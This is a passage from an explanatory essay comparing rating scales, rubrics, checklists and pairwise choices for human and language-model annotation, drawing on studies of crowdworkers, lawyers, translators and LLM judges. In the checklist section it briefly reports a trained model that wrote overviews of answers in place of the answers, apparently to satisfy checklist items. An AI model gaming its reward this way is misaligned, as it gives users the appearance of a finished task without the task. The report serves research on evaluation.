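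Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. They expected each size to beat the next smaller one, human stories to beat the smallest model's, and human stories to be level with the largest model's. Average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 confirmed two of these five expectations. In two of the other three cases, the larger model scored higher than the next smaller one, but not significantly. When the same people instead estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another, their answers confirmed all five expectations.

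Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject too little data as an explanation because they calculated that the test had almost full power to detect differences as large as the ones they observed. That calculation is hard to reconcile with the test not finding those differences significant. The experiment also can't show that unequal steps caused the failure, since the two questions differed in other ways. The alternative gives the probability that one system is better but, as they acknowledge, doesn't measure how much better.

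In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) re-analysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing to see how much unequal steps matter in practice. Some relabelling of the scale points would reverse the sign of about 60% of the results, but plausible relabellings would reverse only about 25%. To decide what was plausible, they ran experiments on how people use scales and found that most treat the steps as equal or nearly equal. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure than their signs. Even plausible relabellings could considerably change the effect of unemployment relative to that of income.

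Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range. The relabelling in the table has an unevenness of 0.33, but X and Y already tie at 0.08, when each step up to 4 has size 0.8 and each of the next two has size 1.2. So if annotators score texts roughly as people answer surveys, averages will usually rank systems correctly when the differences between them are large. Averages are less reliable for ranking systems that are close together and for showing that one improvement was twice as large as another.

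Researchers can also estimate the steps instead of assuming that they are equal. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for scores of summaries with a many-facet Rasch model. Leaving out a term for the aspect under judgment, the model is

*log [P(score is k + 1) / P(score is k)] = quality − severity − threshold of step k*

Severity is an offset with the opposite sign. The thresholds can be any distance apart, but annotators do not each have their own stretch.

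In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted a similar model to nine language models' answers to ten questions about hateful comments. On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so some middle answers were never the most likely for any comment. The language models still agreed quite well on violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, which shows that annotators can agree on their scores even when the steps of the scale do not work as intended. People also had trouble with these scales, and the creators of the data had already cut the genocide question from five possible answers to two.

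### Rubrics and checklists

The main reply to these problems is to split the score up. A rubric is a list of criteria that annotators score separately and then add up, and a checklist is a rubric whose criteria are yes-or-no questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the total as

*total = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ*

where *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the weight of that criterion. They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. A small rubric for the poems might look like this.

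| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the form of a sonnet | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Mentions roses and a lake | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Has no grammatical errors | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Contains a fresh image | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

An annotator no longer has to decide how many points to deduct for "I doth". Ana and Ben would give the same totals as long as they agreed on the answers to four fairly simple questions. But someone still had to choose the weights. With equal weights, the clumsy sonnet and the doggerel would tie at 0.50. The scores are consistent because the rubric's writer settled the question Ana and Ben disagreed on, but their consistency doesn't show that the writer settled it well.

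Developers now train models on such totals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically, and as a supplement on tasks whose answers can. In this work, language models usually write and apply the rubrics, so it tests the rubric format more than it tests human annotators.

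Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made checklists for 130,000 real instructions. For each instruction, they collected answers of varying quality and had a language model list the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item. A large model then scored two new answers on every item, with help from a small program when an item could be checked exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item and trained a smaller model to prefer the answer with the higher total. The training did not use the size of the difference between the totals.

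The smaller model improved on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered that share to 69.5%, although Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples, a single score did not distinguish a correct Spanish translation of a greeting from a string of fragments in several languages. The large model gave both 100 points. When it scored the same texts on a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

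Checklists also have weaknesses. In early runs, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, apparently because this satisfied the checklist items. Viswanathan and colleagues added a general requirement to every checklist to discourage this. Checklists were also worse than Skywork at picking the better of two answers on the benchmark RewardBench. On reasoning pairs, for example, checklists were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Skywork.

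Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using a second language model to judge its answers. The model did better when the judge used rubrics than when the judge gave direct scores from 1 to 10, with relative gains of up to 31% on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also uses rubrics, which may favor a model trained on them, but the science test doesn't.

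Their other comparisons suggest that the weighted sum wasn't the main source of the gain. The best version dropped the formula and had the judge read the rubric before giving one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Removing the importance labels from the rubrics also made little difference (38.8% without them on HealthBench, 37.2% with them). In a separate set of runs, the result was 23.9% with direct scoring, 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric written with the help of a reference answer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge a concrete picture of a good answer, which annotators also lack when a guideline defines only the ends of the scale.

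### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with choices, using human experts. The study recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years of experience and took 30 tasks from a collection by Harvey, a legal software company. One task is to summarise a credit agreement for a regulatory filing. Legal experts had already written a rubric for every task.

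To have something to check the judgments against, Yang and colleagues asked a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate answers. The prompt set the level for six qualities at once: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The researchers deliberately kept the differences subtle, and another language model preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 trials.

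For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
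| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row pools the judgments of all the lawyers who worked on a task, while the second uses one lawyer's judgment of one pair of answers at a time and counts tied rubric scores as half right. In the second row, comparisons did better by 12.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6. They did better at every level of experience, though only by 5 points among lawyers with at least 20 years in practice. They also did better with each of eight language models judging in place of the lawyers.

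The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels in each task. If each choice is independent and has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if the chance is 54.2%. The correlation for a task is also coarse because there are only three levels. Without ties it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.908 is what one would get if the order was perfect in 24 or 25 of the tasks and had one such swap in the rest, so it shouldn't be read as the share of individual choices that were right.

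The rubrics' poor result has more than one possible explanation. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer got more points only slightly more often than the worse one. Across all comparisons between excellent and good answers, for example, the excellent answer got more points in 13.3% and the good answer in 11.1%. The criteria didn't pick up much of the intended difference between levels, though the lawyers weren't simply giving every answer full marks, since the totals varied widely.

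This may be a fault of these particular rubrics. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, usually completeness. An annotator who checks only whether a memo mentions a certain clause will give a subtle discussion of the clause the same mark as a plain one. Adding annotators wouldn't fix this, because they would all apply the same criteria. A rubric with more items on depth and nuance might have worked better.

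The lawyers' choices may also have had an unfair advantage, because the higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with a new version of the worse answer that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

They interpret this with a simple model, in which *L* is the part of the advantage that goes with length and *Q* is the rest:

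- before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3
- after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

The solution is *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the original advantage above chance was associated with length. With answers of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. This is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and the follow-up didn't test how length affected the rubric scores. The share of the advantage that remains after accounting for length is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8% to 56.5%.

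*L* may not be entirely bias. A longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have become better as well as longer. But lawyers who compare two long documents in less than two minutes may be relying partly on length, which would help explain their speed and success.

JudgmentBench is good evidence that experts can order complex answers faster by choosing between them than by filling in a rubric, and that its rubrics tracked the intended quality poorly. It is weaker evidence that choices track quality well. It doesn't test whether choices are easier than scores, because no lawyer gave a single overall score without a rubric.

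Rubrics also provide information that a choice leaves out. If a lawyer prefers one memo to another, the choice doesn't show whether the other memo missed a deadline or was only badly organised. A completed rubric does, so a developer can see which failures a model repeats, and a client can object to a particular criterion or weight. If one memo gets 18 points and another gets 11, the rubric also gives a gap of 7 points, but this measures how much better the first memo is only if the weights are right.

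Developers can combine methods. Yang and colleagues suggest that annotators could use a rubric as a guide for comparing answers instead of adding up its points. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that annotators who judge separate qualities, such as coherence and grammar, also say which text they prefer, since an unweighted average of the scores treats all the qualities as equally important.

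## Why choosing between two answers is easier, and when it is not

The lawyers in JudgmentBench took less than half as long to compare two memos as to fill in a rubric for one. Choosing can be easier partly because a choice doesn't depend on how an annotator uses the numbers on a scale, and partly because a second answer gives the annotator something to compare the first one with. Neither advantage helps much if the annotator doesn't know which requirement matters more or can't tell whether an answer is correct.

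### What cancels in a comparison

In the simple model of the previous section, an annotator's score is *offset + stretch × quality + noise*. If the same annotator scores poems A and B, the difference between the scores is

*score of A − score of B = stretch × (quality of A − quality of B) + (noise for A − noise for B)*

The offset has dropped out, because it was in both scores. The stretch is still there, but multiplying a gap by a positive number can't change its sign. So if we ignore the noise and keep only the sign, the stretch drops out too. For the three annotators from the earlier example, who scored poems with qualities 6, 4 and 2, this gives:

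| Annotator | Offset | Stretch | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Winner of both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Dan | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Eve | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | A |

A developer can combine choices from Cara, Dan and Eve without knowing how each of them uses the scale. Their scales don't need equal steps either, because the better poem gets the higher number on any scale that keeps the order. But the choices don't show the size of a gap, since Cara's leads of 2 and 4 are both recorded as "A wins".

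The offset cancels only if it is the same for both answers. If Cara adds a point to anything that rhymes, the point cancels when she compares two sonnets but not when she compares a sonnet with a poem in free verse.

Noise complicates the argument about the stretch. Suppose that each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ignore rounding. The difference between two scores then has noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Cara's scores for A and B are 2 points apart on average, so she would score B higher than A about 8% of the time. Dan's are only 1 point apart on average, so he would do so about 24% of the time. Subtracting Dan's scores is therefore a less reliable way to pick the winner than subtracting Cara's, even though Cara and Dan see the poems in the same way.

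A direct choice can avoid this problem if the noise comes from turning an impression into a number, because Dan never has to produce a number. If the noise is in the impression itself, the model becomes *offset + stretch × (quality + noise)*. The stretch then multiplies the gap and the noise equally, so Dan's winners are as reliable as Cara's whether they score the answers or choose between them directly.

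Rounding can hide a difference that people can see. In an early report of two experiments, *A Case for Ordinal Peer-evaluation in MOOCs*, Shah, Bradley and colleagues (2013) asked some people what percentage of a box a circle filled and others which of two circles filled more of its box. When the researchers converted the percentages into choices, 13.5% were wrong and another 15.7% were ties. People who chose directly were wrong 6.5% of the time.

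### The second answer as a standard

The cancellation would work even if people found choosing and scoring equally hard. The psychological argument is that some features of an answer mean little to someone who sees only that answer.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Some students saw both of the dictionaries below, others saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay. The average prices are from Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning.

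| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | like new | torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. In Hsee's terms, the condition is easy to evaluate independently and the number of entries is hard to. Students who saw one dictionary had to rely mostly on its condition, while those who saw both could tell that 20,000 entries was good, at least compared with 10,000.

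The $4 difference between the dictionaries when each was seen alone could easily be chance (p = 0.1). The hypothesis predicts a change between the two ways of showing them, and the evidence for that change is much stronger (p < 0.001).

In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students set salaries for programmers who would work in a fictional computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Hsee asked the students who saw only one candidate whether they had any idea how good these figures were. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that these students set a salary of $32,700 for the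 candidate with better grades and $26,800 for the one with more experience. Students who saw both candidates set $31,200 for the one with better grades and $33,200 for the one with more experience.

Hsee and colleagues also describe how much a person needs to know to judge a number by itself. Their example is an applicant to business school with a score of 610 on an entrance test, and another with 590. Someone who sees both will prefer the 610, as long as they know that higher is better. For people who see only one applicant, the predictions depend on what else they know:

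| What the person knows about the scores | Predicted judgments of 610 and 590 |
|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | about the same |
| The average is 500 | both good, and about the same |
| The average is 600 | one good, the other bad |
| They run from 400 to 800 | slightly different |
| They run from 550 to 650 | clearly different |

Guidelines that describe a 1 and a 7 are meant to give annotators the kind of knowledge in the last two rows. That knowledge is easier to provide for a test score than for a poem. An annotator who reads only the clumsy sonnet will notice the error "I doth" without needing a comparison, but may not know whether the images are fresh for a model's poem about roses. Reading the good sonnet next to it helps much more with judging the images than with judging the grammar.

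When people judge two options separately, they can even rate one lower although it contains everything good about the other. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge a dinner set of 24 intact pieces, or a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than others judged the larger set alone, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. An annotator might similarly score a long answer with one visible slip lower than a short answer that says much less, and notice the problem only when they see the two side by side.

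These experiments support showing answers side by side more than they support replacing scores with choices. The students who saw both dictionaries still named a price for each. An annotator could likewise read two poems together and score both, using each as a standard for the other. Judging answers separately and judging them together also differ only by degree. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another may remember the earlier ones, so an annotator who rates five answers to the same instruction in a row is already comparing them to some extent.

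Comparing answers side by side also doesn't guarantee a better judgment, because people give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone, whether or not those features matter. The number of entries in a dictionary probably does matter more than the cover. But in a legal memo, the feature that gains weight may be length, which is easy to compare and seems to have influenced the lawyers in JudgmentBench.

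### When one answer is better in every respect

A standard helps an annotator judge each requirement, but the annotator still has to combine them. Suppose that an answer's quality is a weighted sum of how well it meets each requirement. The gap between answers *x* and *y* is then

*gap = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)*

where *wⱼ* is the weight of requirement *j*, and *xⱼ* and *yⱼ* are how well the two answers meet it. If *x* is at least as good as *y* on every requirement and better on at least one, *x* is said to dominate *y*. No term in the sum is then negative and at least one is positive, so *x* wins with any positive weights. The annotator doesn't have to know the weights, and it makes no difference whether the instruction has two requirements or twenty.

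If each answer is better than the other on a different criterion, the annotator needs weights again. Earlier, the good sonnet (A) scored 6 for form and 6 for content, the clumsy sonnet (B) 6 and 2, and the free verse (D) 2 and 6. Suppose we add a poem E, a flawless sonnet with almost no content, which scores 7 and 2. Let *w* be the weight of form and 1 − *w* the weight of content.

| Pair | Lead of the first poem | When the first poem wins |
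|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4(1 − *w*) | always, unless content counts for nothing |
| A and E | 4 − 5*w* | when *w* is below 0.8 |
| B and D | 8*w* − 4 | when *w* is above 0.5 |

Ana gives form a weight of 0.7, and Ben gives it 0.3. Both prefer A to E, although E has the better form. They disagree about B and D because 0.5 lies between their weights.

Choosing is still easier for an annotator than scoring. To score poem E from 1 to 7, an annotator needs a fairly exact weight, since the total is 5.5 with Ana's weights and 3.5 with Ben's. To choose between A and E, the annotator only needs to know that form counts for less than 80%. But an annotator who finds form and content about equally important will have trouble choosing between B and D, and may well choose differently the next day. With a scale, this annotator could at least give both poems a 4.

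How often one answer dominates the other depends on how many requirements they differ on. If two answers never tie on a requirement and each is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, independently of the rest, the chance that one is ahead on all *k* requirements is 2 × (½)ᵏ. This is 50% for two requirements, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten.

Real answers tie on many requirements, though. Two poems may both mention roses and a lake, for instance. If answers tie on three quarters of the requirements, as they did on the rubric criteria in JudgmentBench, the chance that one dominates the other is about 41% even with ten requirements. An answer that is better in one respect is also often better in others, which raises the chance further. So the choice needn't be hard when the instruction is long, if the answers differ in only a few ways. Even a short instruction, such as a request to explain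 a disease briefly and completely, can make the choice very hard.

### Seven experiments on choosing and scoring

In the experiments that Shah and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2014, five of the seven tasks had a correct answer and only one thing to judge, such as a person's age or the pitch of a piano key, so nobody had to weigh one requirement against another. The other two tasks had no correct answer. In one, people judged how relevant images were to the search query "Internet". In the other, they judged ten advertising taglines on originality, clarity and relevance to the product, which could involve trade-offs.

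*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiments again, with some figures changed. In each cell below, the first number is for people who chose directly and the second is for people who gave numbers. The error rates for the second group come from converting their numbers into choices and counting each tie as half an error.

| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median seconds, 2014 | Median seconds, 2015 |
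|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 | 98 / 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 305 | 84 / 144 |
| Pitch of piano keys | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 | 66 / 134 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 144 / 525 | 316 / 525 |
| Relevance of images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 | 105 / 185 |
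| Advertising taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 | 251 / 342 |

For the images and the taglines, "error" means that people disagreed with each other, not that they were wrong. Direct choices did better in all seven tasks in the 2014 version. In the later version they did better in six, and their small advantage on the taglines became a small disadvantage. On the later figures, people using either method agreed about taglines little more often than if they had tossed coins, which would have made them disagree about half the time.

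The large advantage for distances also shrank to 3 percentage points. The benefit is now clearest for circles and piano keys, the tasks least like texts. Spelling and taglines, the two tasks that involve reading, show almost none. Counting misspelled words is probably hard for a different reason than scoring a poem, since a person can overlook a mistake in either version of the task.

These results may seem to contradict a rule of information theory, the data processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add information about whatever the data came from. If *Q* stands for the true qualities, *S* for a person's scores and *f(S)* for the order one gets by sorting them, then

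*I(Q; f(S)) ≤ I(Q; S)*

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Sorted scores therefore can't tell us more about quality than the scores themselves. But a direct choice is a new judgment, not a sorted score. A photocopy can't show more than the photograph it was made from, but a second photograph can.

The comparison in the table also puts scores at a slight disadvantage, because converting them into choices discards the sizes of the differences. For three of the tasks, the researchers estimated the true values without this step. They repeatedly drew five people who gave scores and five who made choices, averaged the scores, and fitted the choices with the Thurstone model, which is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model.

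| Task | Squared error, choices / scores | Rank correlation, choices / scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.547 / 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano keys | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.513 / 0.304 |

The rank correlation here is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Choices gave a better order than scores in all three tasks. They also gave more accurate values for distances and pitches, while scores were very slightly more accurate for spelling. So choices can be better than scores even for estimating sizes, if each choice is reliable enough.

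The results for distances are puzzling, however. A rank correlation of 0.085 means that only about 54% of pairs were in the right order, which fits the original error rate of 46% much better than the later 20%. The correlation and the 20% error rate could both be correct, since one person who guesses wildly can ruin an average of five, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on this task.

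### Did choosing really save time?

The times in the table are for whole tasks, so the time saved per judgment depends on how many pairs people compared, which Shah and colleagues don't report.

The early report describes 25 questions in both versions of the circle task, with one circle per question for some people and two for others. If the later experiment used the same format, a choice took about 3.9 seconds and an estimate about 7.2, so choosing was faster even though it involved looking at two circles.

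For the photographs, the saving nearly disappears if each one appeared in only one pair. It looks likely that each did, because the pairs didn't link all the photographs together, which is why the researchers couldn't estimate the ages from the choices.

For the taglines, a choice may have taken less time than a score or more, depending on how many choices people made. Ten scores in 342 seconds is 34 seconds each. Ten choices in 251 seconds would be 25 seconds each, but five would be 50. Annotators have to read both texts to compare them, and reading a long answer probably takes up a larger share of the time than looking at a circle does. Choosing is therefore likely to save less time with texts, unless annotators have to read each answer several times to decide on a score.

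### Translators who marked errors

Reading two texts together can help even when annotators don't choose between them. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations of news from Chinese to English and from English to German. The translators worked in three ways:

- marking the errors in one translation, with a category and a severity for each error
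- marking errors in the same way, but in two translations side by side
- saying which of two translations was better or much better, or that they were about the same, without marking errors

In the settings with marked errors, the researchers computed a score for each translation from the severity and category of its errors. The same three translators judged every translation in all three settings. The researchers then measured how much the three agreed on which translation was better, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

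| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, only choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Agreement was low in every case, partly because the researchers deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. It was highest when translators saw two translations and still marked the errors. When they only chose between the two, agreement was barely higher than when they judged one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that a translator who only chooses has to weigh accuracy against style all at once, which is again the problem of weights, while marking errors breaks the decision into smaller ones. Choosing did cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

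The side-by-side view had a much larger effect on how consistently each translator treated the same error. When the same error appeared in two translations of a sentence, translators who saw the translations separately marked the same words in both only 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. Translators who saw them together did so 67% and 79% of the time. Consistency also improved for translations they hadn't seen next to each other, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Song and colleagues think comparing translations may have clarified the translators' standards for what counts as an error.

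When two translations are shown together, some of the gain in consistency is almost automatic, because a translator who marks a phrase on the left can see it again on the right. The translator can also mark that phrase the same way in both and be wrong both times. The results show that judgments became more uniform, which matters for a fair comparison of two systems, but not that the translators found more of the real errors.

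### Students who judged a chatbot's answers

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the two methods on the kind of data developers use to train chatbots. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Half of the conversations were about being helpful and half about avoiding harm. The annotators were 33 computer science graduate students with an hour of training, and two of them judged each conversation. At different times, the same students rated each reply by itself from 1 to 5 and chose the better of the two replies, or neither. When they chose one, they also said whether it was a little or much better.

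| Agreement between two students | From ratings | From choices |
|---|---|---|
| They named the same winner, or both named none | 54% | 59% |
| They didn't name opposite winners | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for the winner | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the full answer | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Kappa is another measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The "full answer" is the rating when people rate, and the winner and the size of its lead when they choose. Choices were slightly ahead on two measures and ratings on the other two. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude they have no evidence that choices are better data or easier to give.

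The conclusion about quality rests on agreement, as in the study of translators. The conclusion about ease does too, because the researchers didn't measure time or effort. But two students could agree equally often under both methods and still find one much more tiring.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that how much students disagreed about a conversation under one method correlated only 0.2 with how much they disagreed about it under the other. They infer that difficulty depends more on the method than on the conversation. But with only two students per conversation, much of the disagreement about any one conversation is chance, which would lower the correlation even if the same conversations were hard under both methods.

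The three sets of results fit together better than their conclusions suggest:

| | Shah and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | mostly one measurable property | accuracy and style of translations | general quality of a chatbot's replies |
| Who judged | online workers | professional translators | graduate students |
| Same people for both methods | no | yes | yes |
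| Measure | correctness in five tasks, agreement in two | agreement and consistency | agreement |
| Benefit of choosing | often clear | very small without marked errors | none found |

Choosing between two answers helped most when people had to judge one property that was hard to put a number on, and helped little or not at all when they had to weigh several. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately gave the students generic instructions that didn't define "quality". One student could therefore prefer a cautious reply and another a useful one, and a comparison can't settle that disagreement. The students' training and their experience with both formats may also have made their ratings more consistent than online workers' ratings, but none of the studies tests this separately.

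### Answers that have to be checked

So far, the annotator could see how well each answer met a requirement. With facts, code and mathematics, this is often the hard part. Suppose two answers explain how to calculate a tax and are equally good, except that one uses the wrong rate. The correct answer dominates, so the annotator doesn't need weights to choose between them. But an annotator who doesn't know the rate can't see which answer dominates, and may pick whichever seems better written.

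Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with long factual answers. A language model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers put factual errors into one of them. Three human annotators then compared the pairs. They declared a tie in 18% of cases. When they picked a winner, they chose the answer without the added errors 77% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, their accuracy was about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

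Unlike the agreement figures for translators and students, this figure measures correctness, at least for the errors that the researchers added. Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's judgments of truthfulness depend partly on how assertive an answer sounds. Annotators who all trusted the more assertive answer would agree perfectly, even when that answer was false.

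Findeis and colleagues also tested language models as judges. When simply asked to pick the better text, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time. This rose to 81% when the system could look up individual claims on the web. A longer prompt, which among other things told the model to write its own answer first, reached 78% without searching and 80% with it. This may be another case where having a standard helps, although the two prompts differed in other ways, and a standard the judge writes is limited by what the judge knows.

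For code and mathematics, the researchers built pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution, using 310 competition programming problems and 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Letting the judge run code improved its choices in many cases, but not all.

A second answer can help an annotator who can't check everything. If two answers give different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, and the annotator knows to check the date. But if both give the same wrong date, comparing them won't reveal the error. An annotator who chooses between two wrong answers still picks a winner, and the record looks the same as if both answers were good.

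### When a language model gives the scores

Language models now do a lot of scoring, and their difficulties with numbers partly differ from people's. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models judge how much fear of immigration people expressed in survey answers, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much speakers in the US Congress were grandstanding. The models, from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, either gave each text a score from 1 to 9 or chose between two texts. The researchers checked the results against values estimated from people's choices about the same texts.

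The direct scores bunched around a few numbers. One of the larger models gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Licht and colleagues suspect that models give some numbers more often because of their training. In one large collection of training text, for example, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". Having the models choose between two texts avoided this problem and produced better measurements than the direct scores.

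But another way of scoring did better than both. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and normally only the chosen one appears. Licht and colleagues took the average of the nine scores, weighted by these probabilities. Here is an invented example with two texts:

| | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
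| Text 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Text 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.7 |

Both texts get a 6 if the model gives only its most likely score, but their averages differ, so the model had distinguished between them. Choices therefore did better than direct scores at least partly because of how the model reported its judgment. The averages help less when a model puts nearly all the probability on one number, as one of the larger models tended to do.

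Scoring also takes much less work than comparing when there are many texts. A model can score the 334 answers in the survey data in 334 steps, but those answers form 55,611 possible pairs. In practice one can compare a sample of the pairs, and the researchers had human judgments for 6,489 of them.

Licht and colleagues also trained smaller models on people's choices, as developers do to train reward models. With as few as 1,000 pairs, the trained models matched or outperformed much larger ones that had only received instructions. Such a trained model scores each new text without comparing it with anything. Training a model on scores derived from the choices required more data.

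All of these results measure how closely the models matched people's judgments. If the people who compared the advertisements mistook a loud voice-over script for a negative one, a model that learned to make the same mistake would score higher.

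## When scores and choices about the same answers disagree

If an annotator gives one poem a 5 and another a 3, we would expect the same annotator to pick the first poem when the two are side by side. This expectation assumes that both tasks read off one underlying quality. Suppose the annotator scores an answer of quality *q* by some rule *h(q)* that gives better answers higher numbers, and in a comparison picks the answer with the larger *q*. Then

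*h(quality of A) > h(quality of B)* exactly when A beats B

Whether annotators score harshly or generously, they should give the higher score to the answer they think is better. So if an annotator scores A higher but picks B in the comparison, their habits with the scale aren't the reason. Either noise changed one of the two judgments, or scoring and comparing measure different things.

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2006) use the term procedure invariance for the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same order. Psychologists have known since around 1970 that this principle fails for gambles.

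### Gamblers who chose one bet and priced the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

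In their first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

In the second experiment, participants gave buying prices instead. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, after long instructions and several chances to change their minds.

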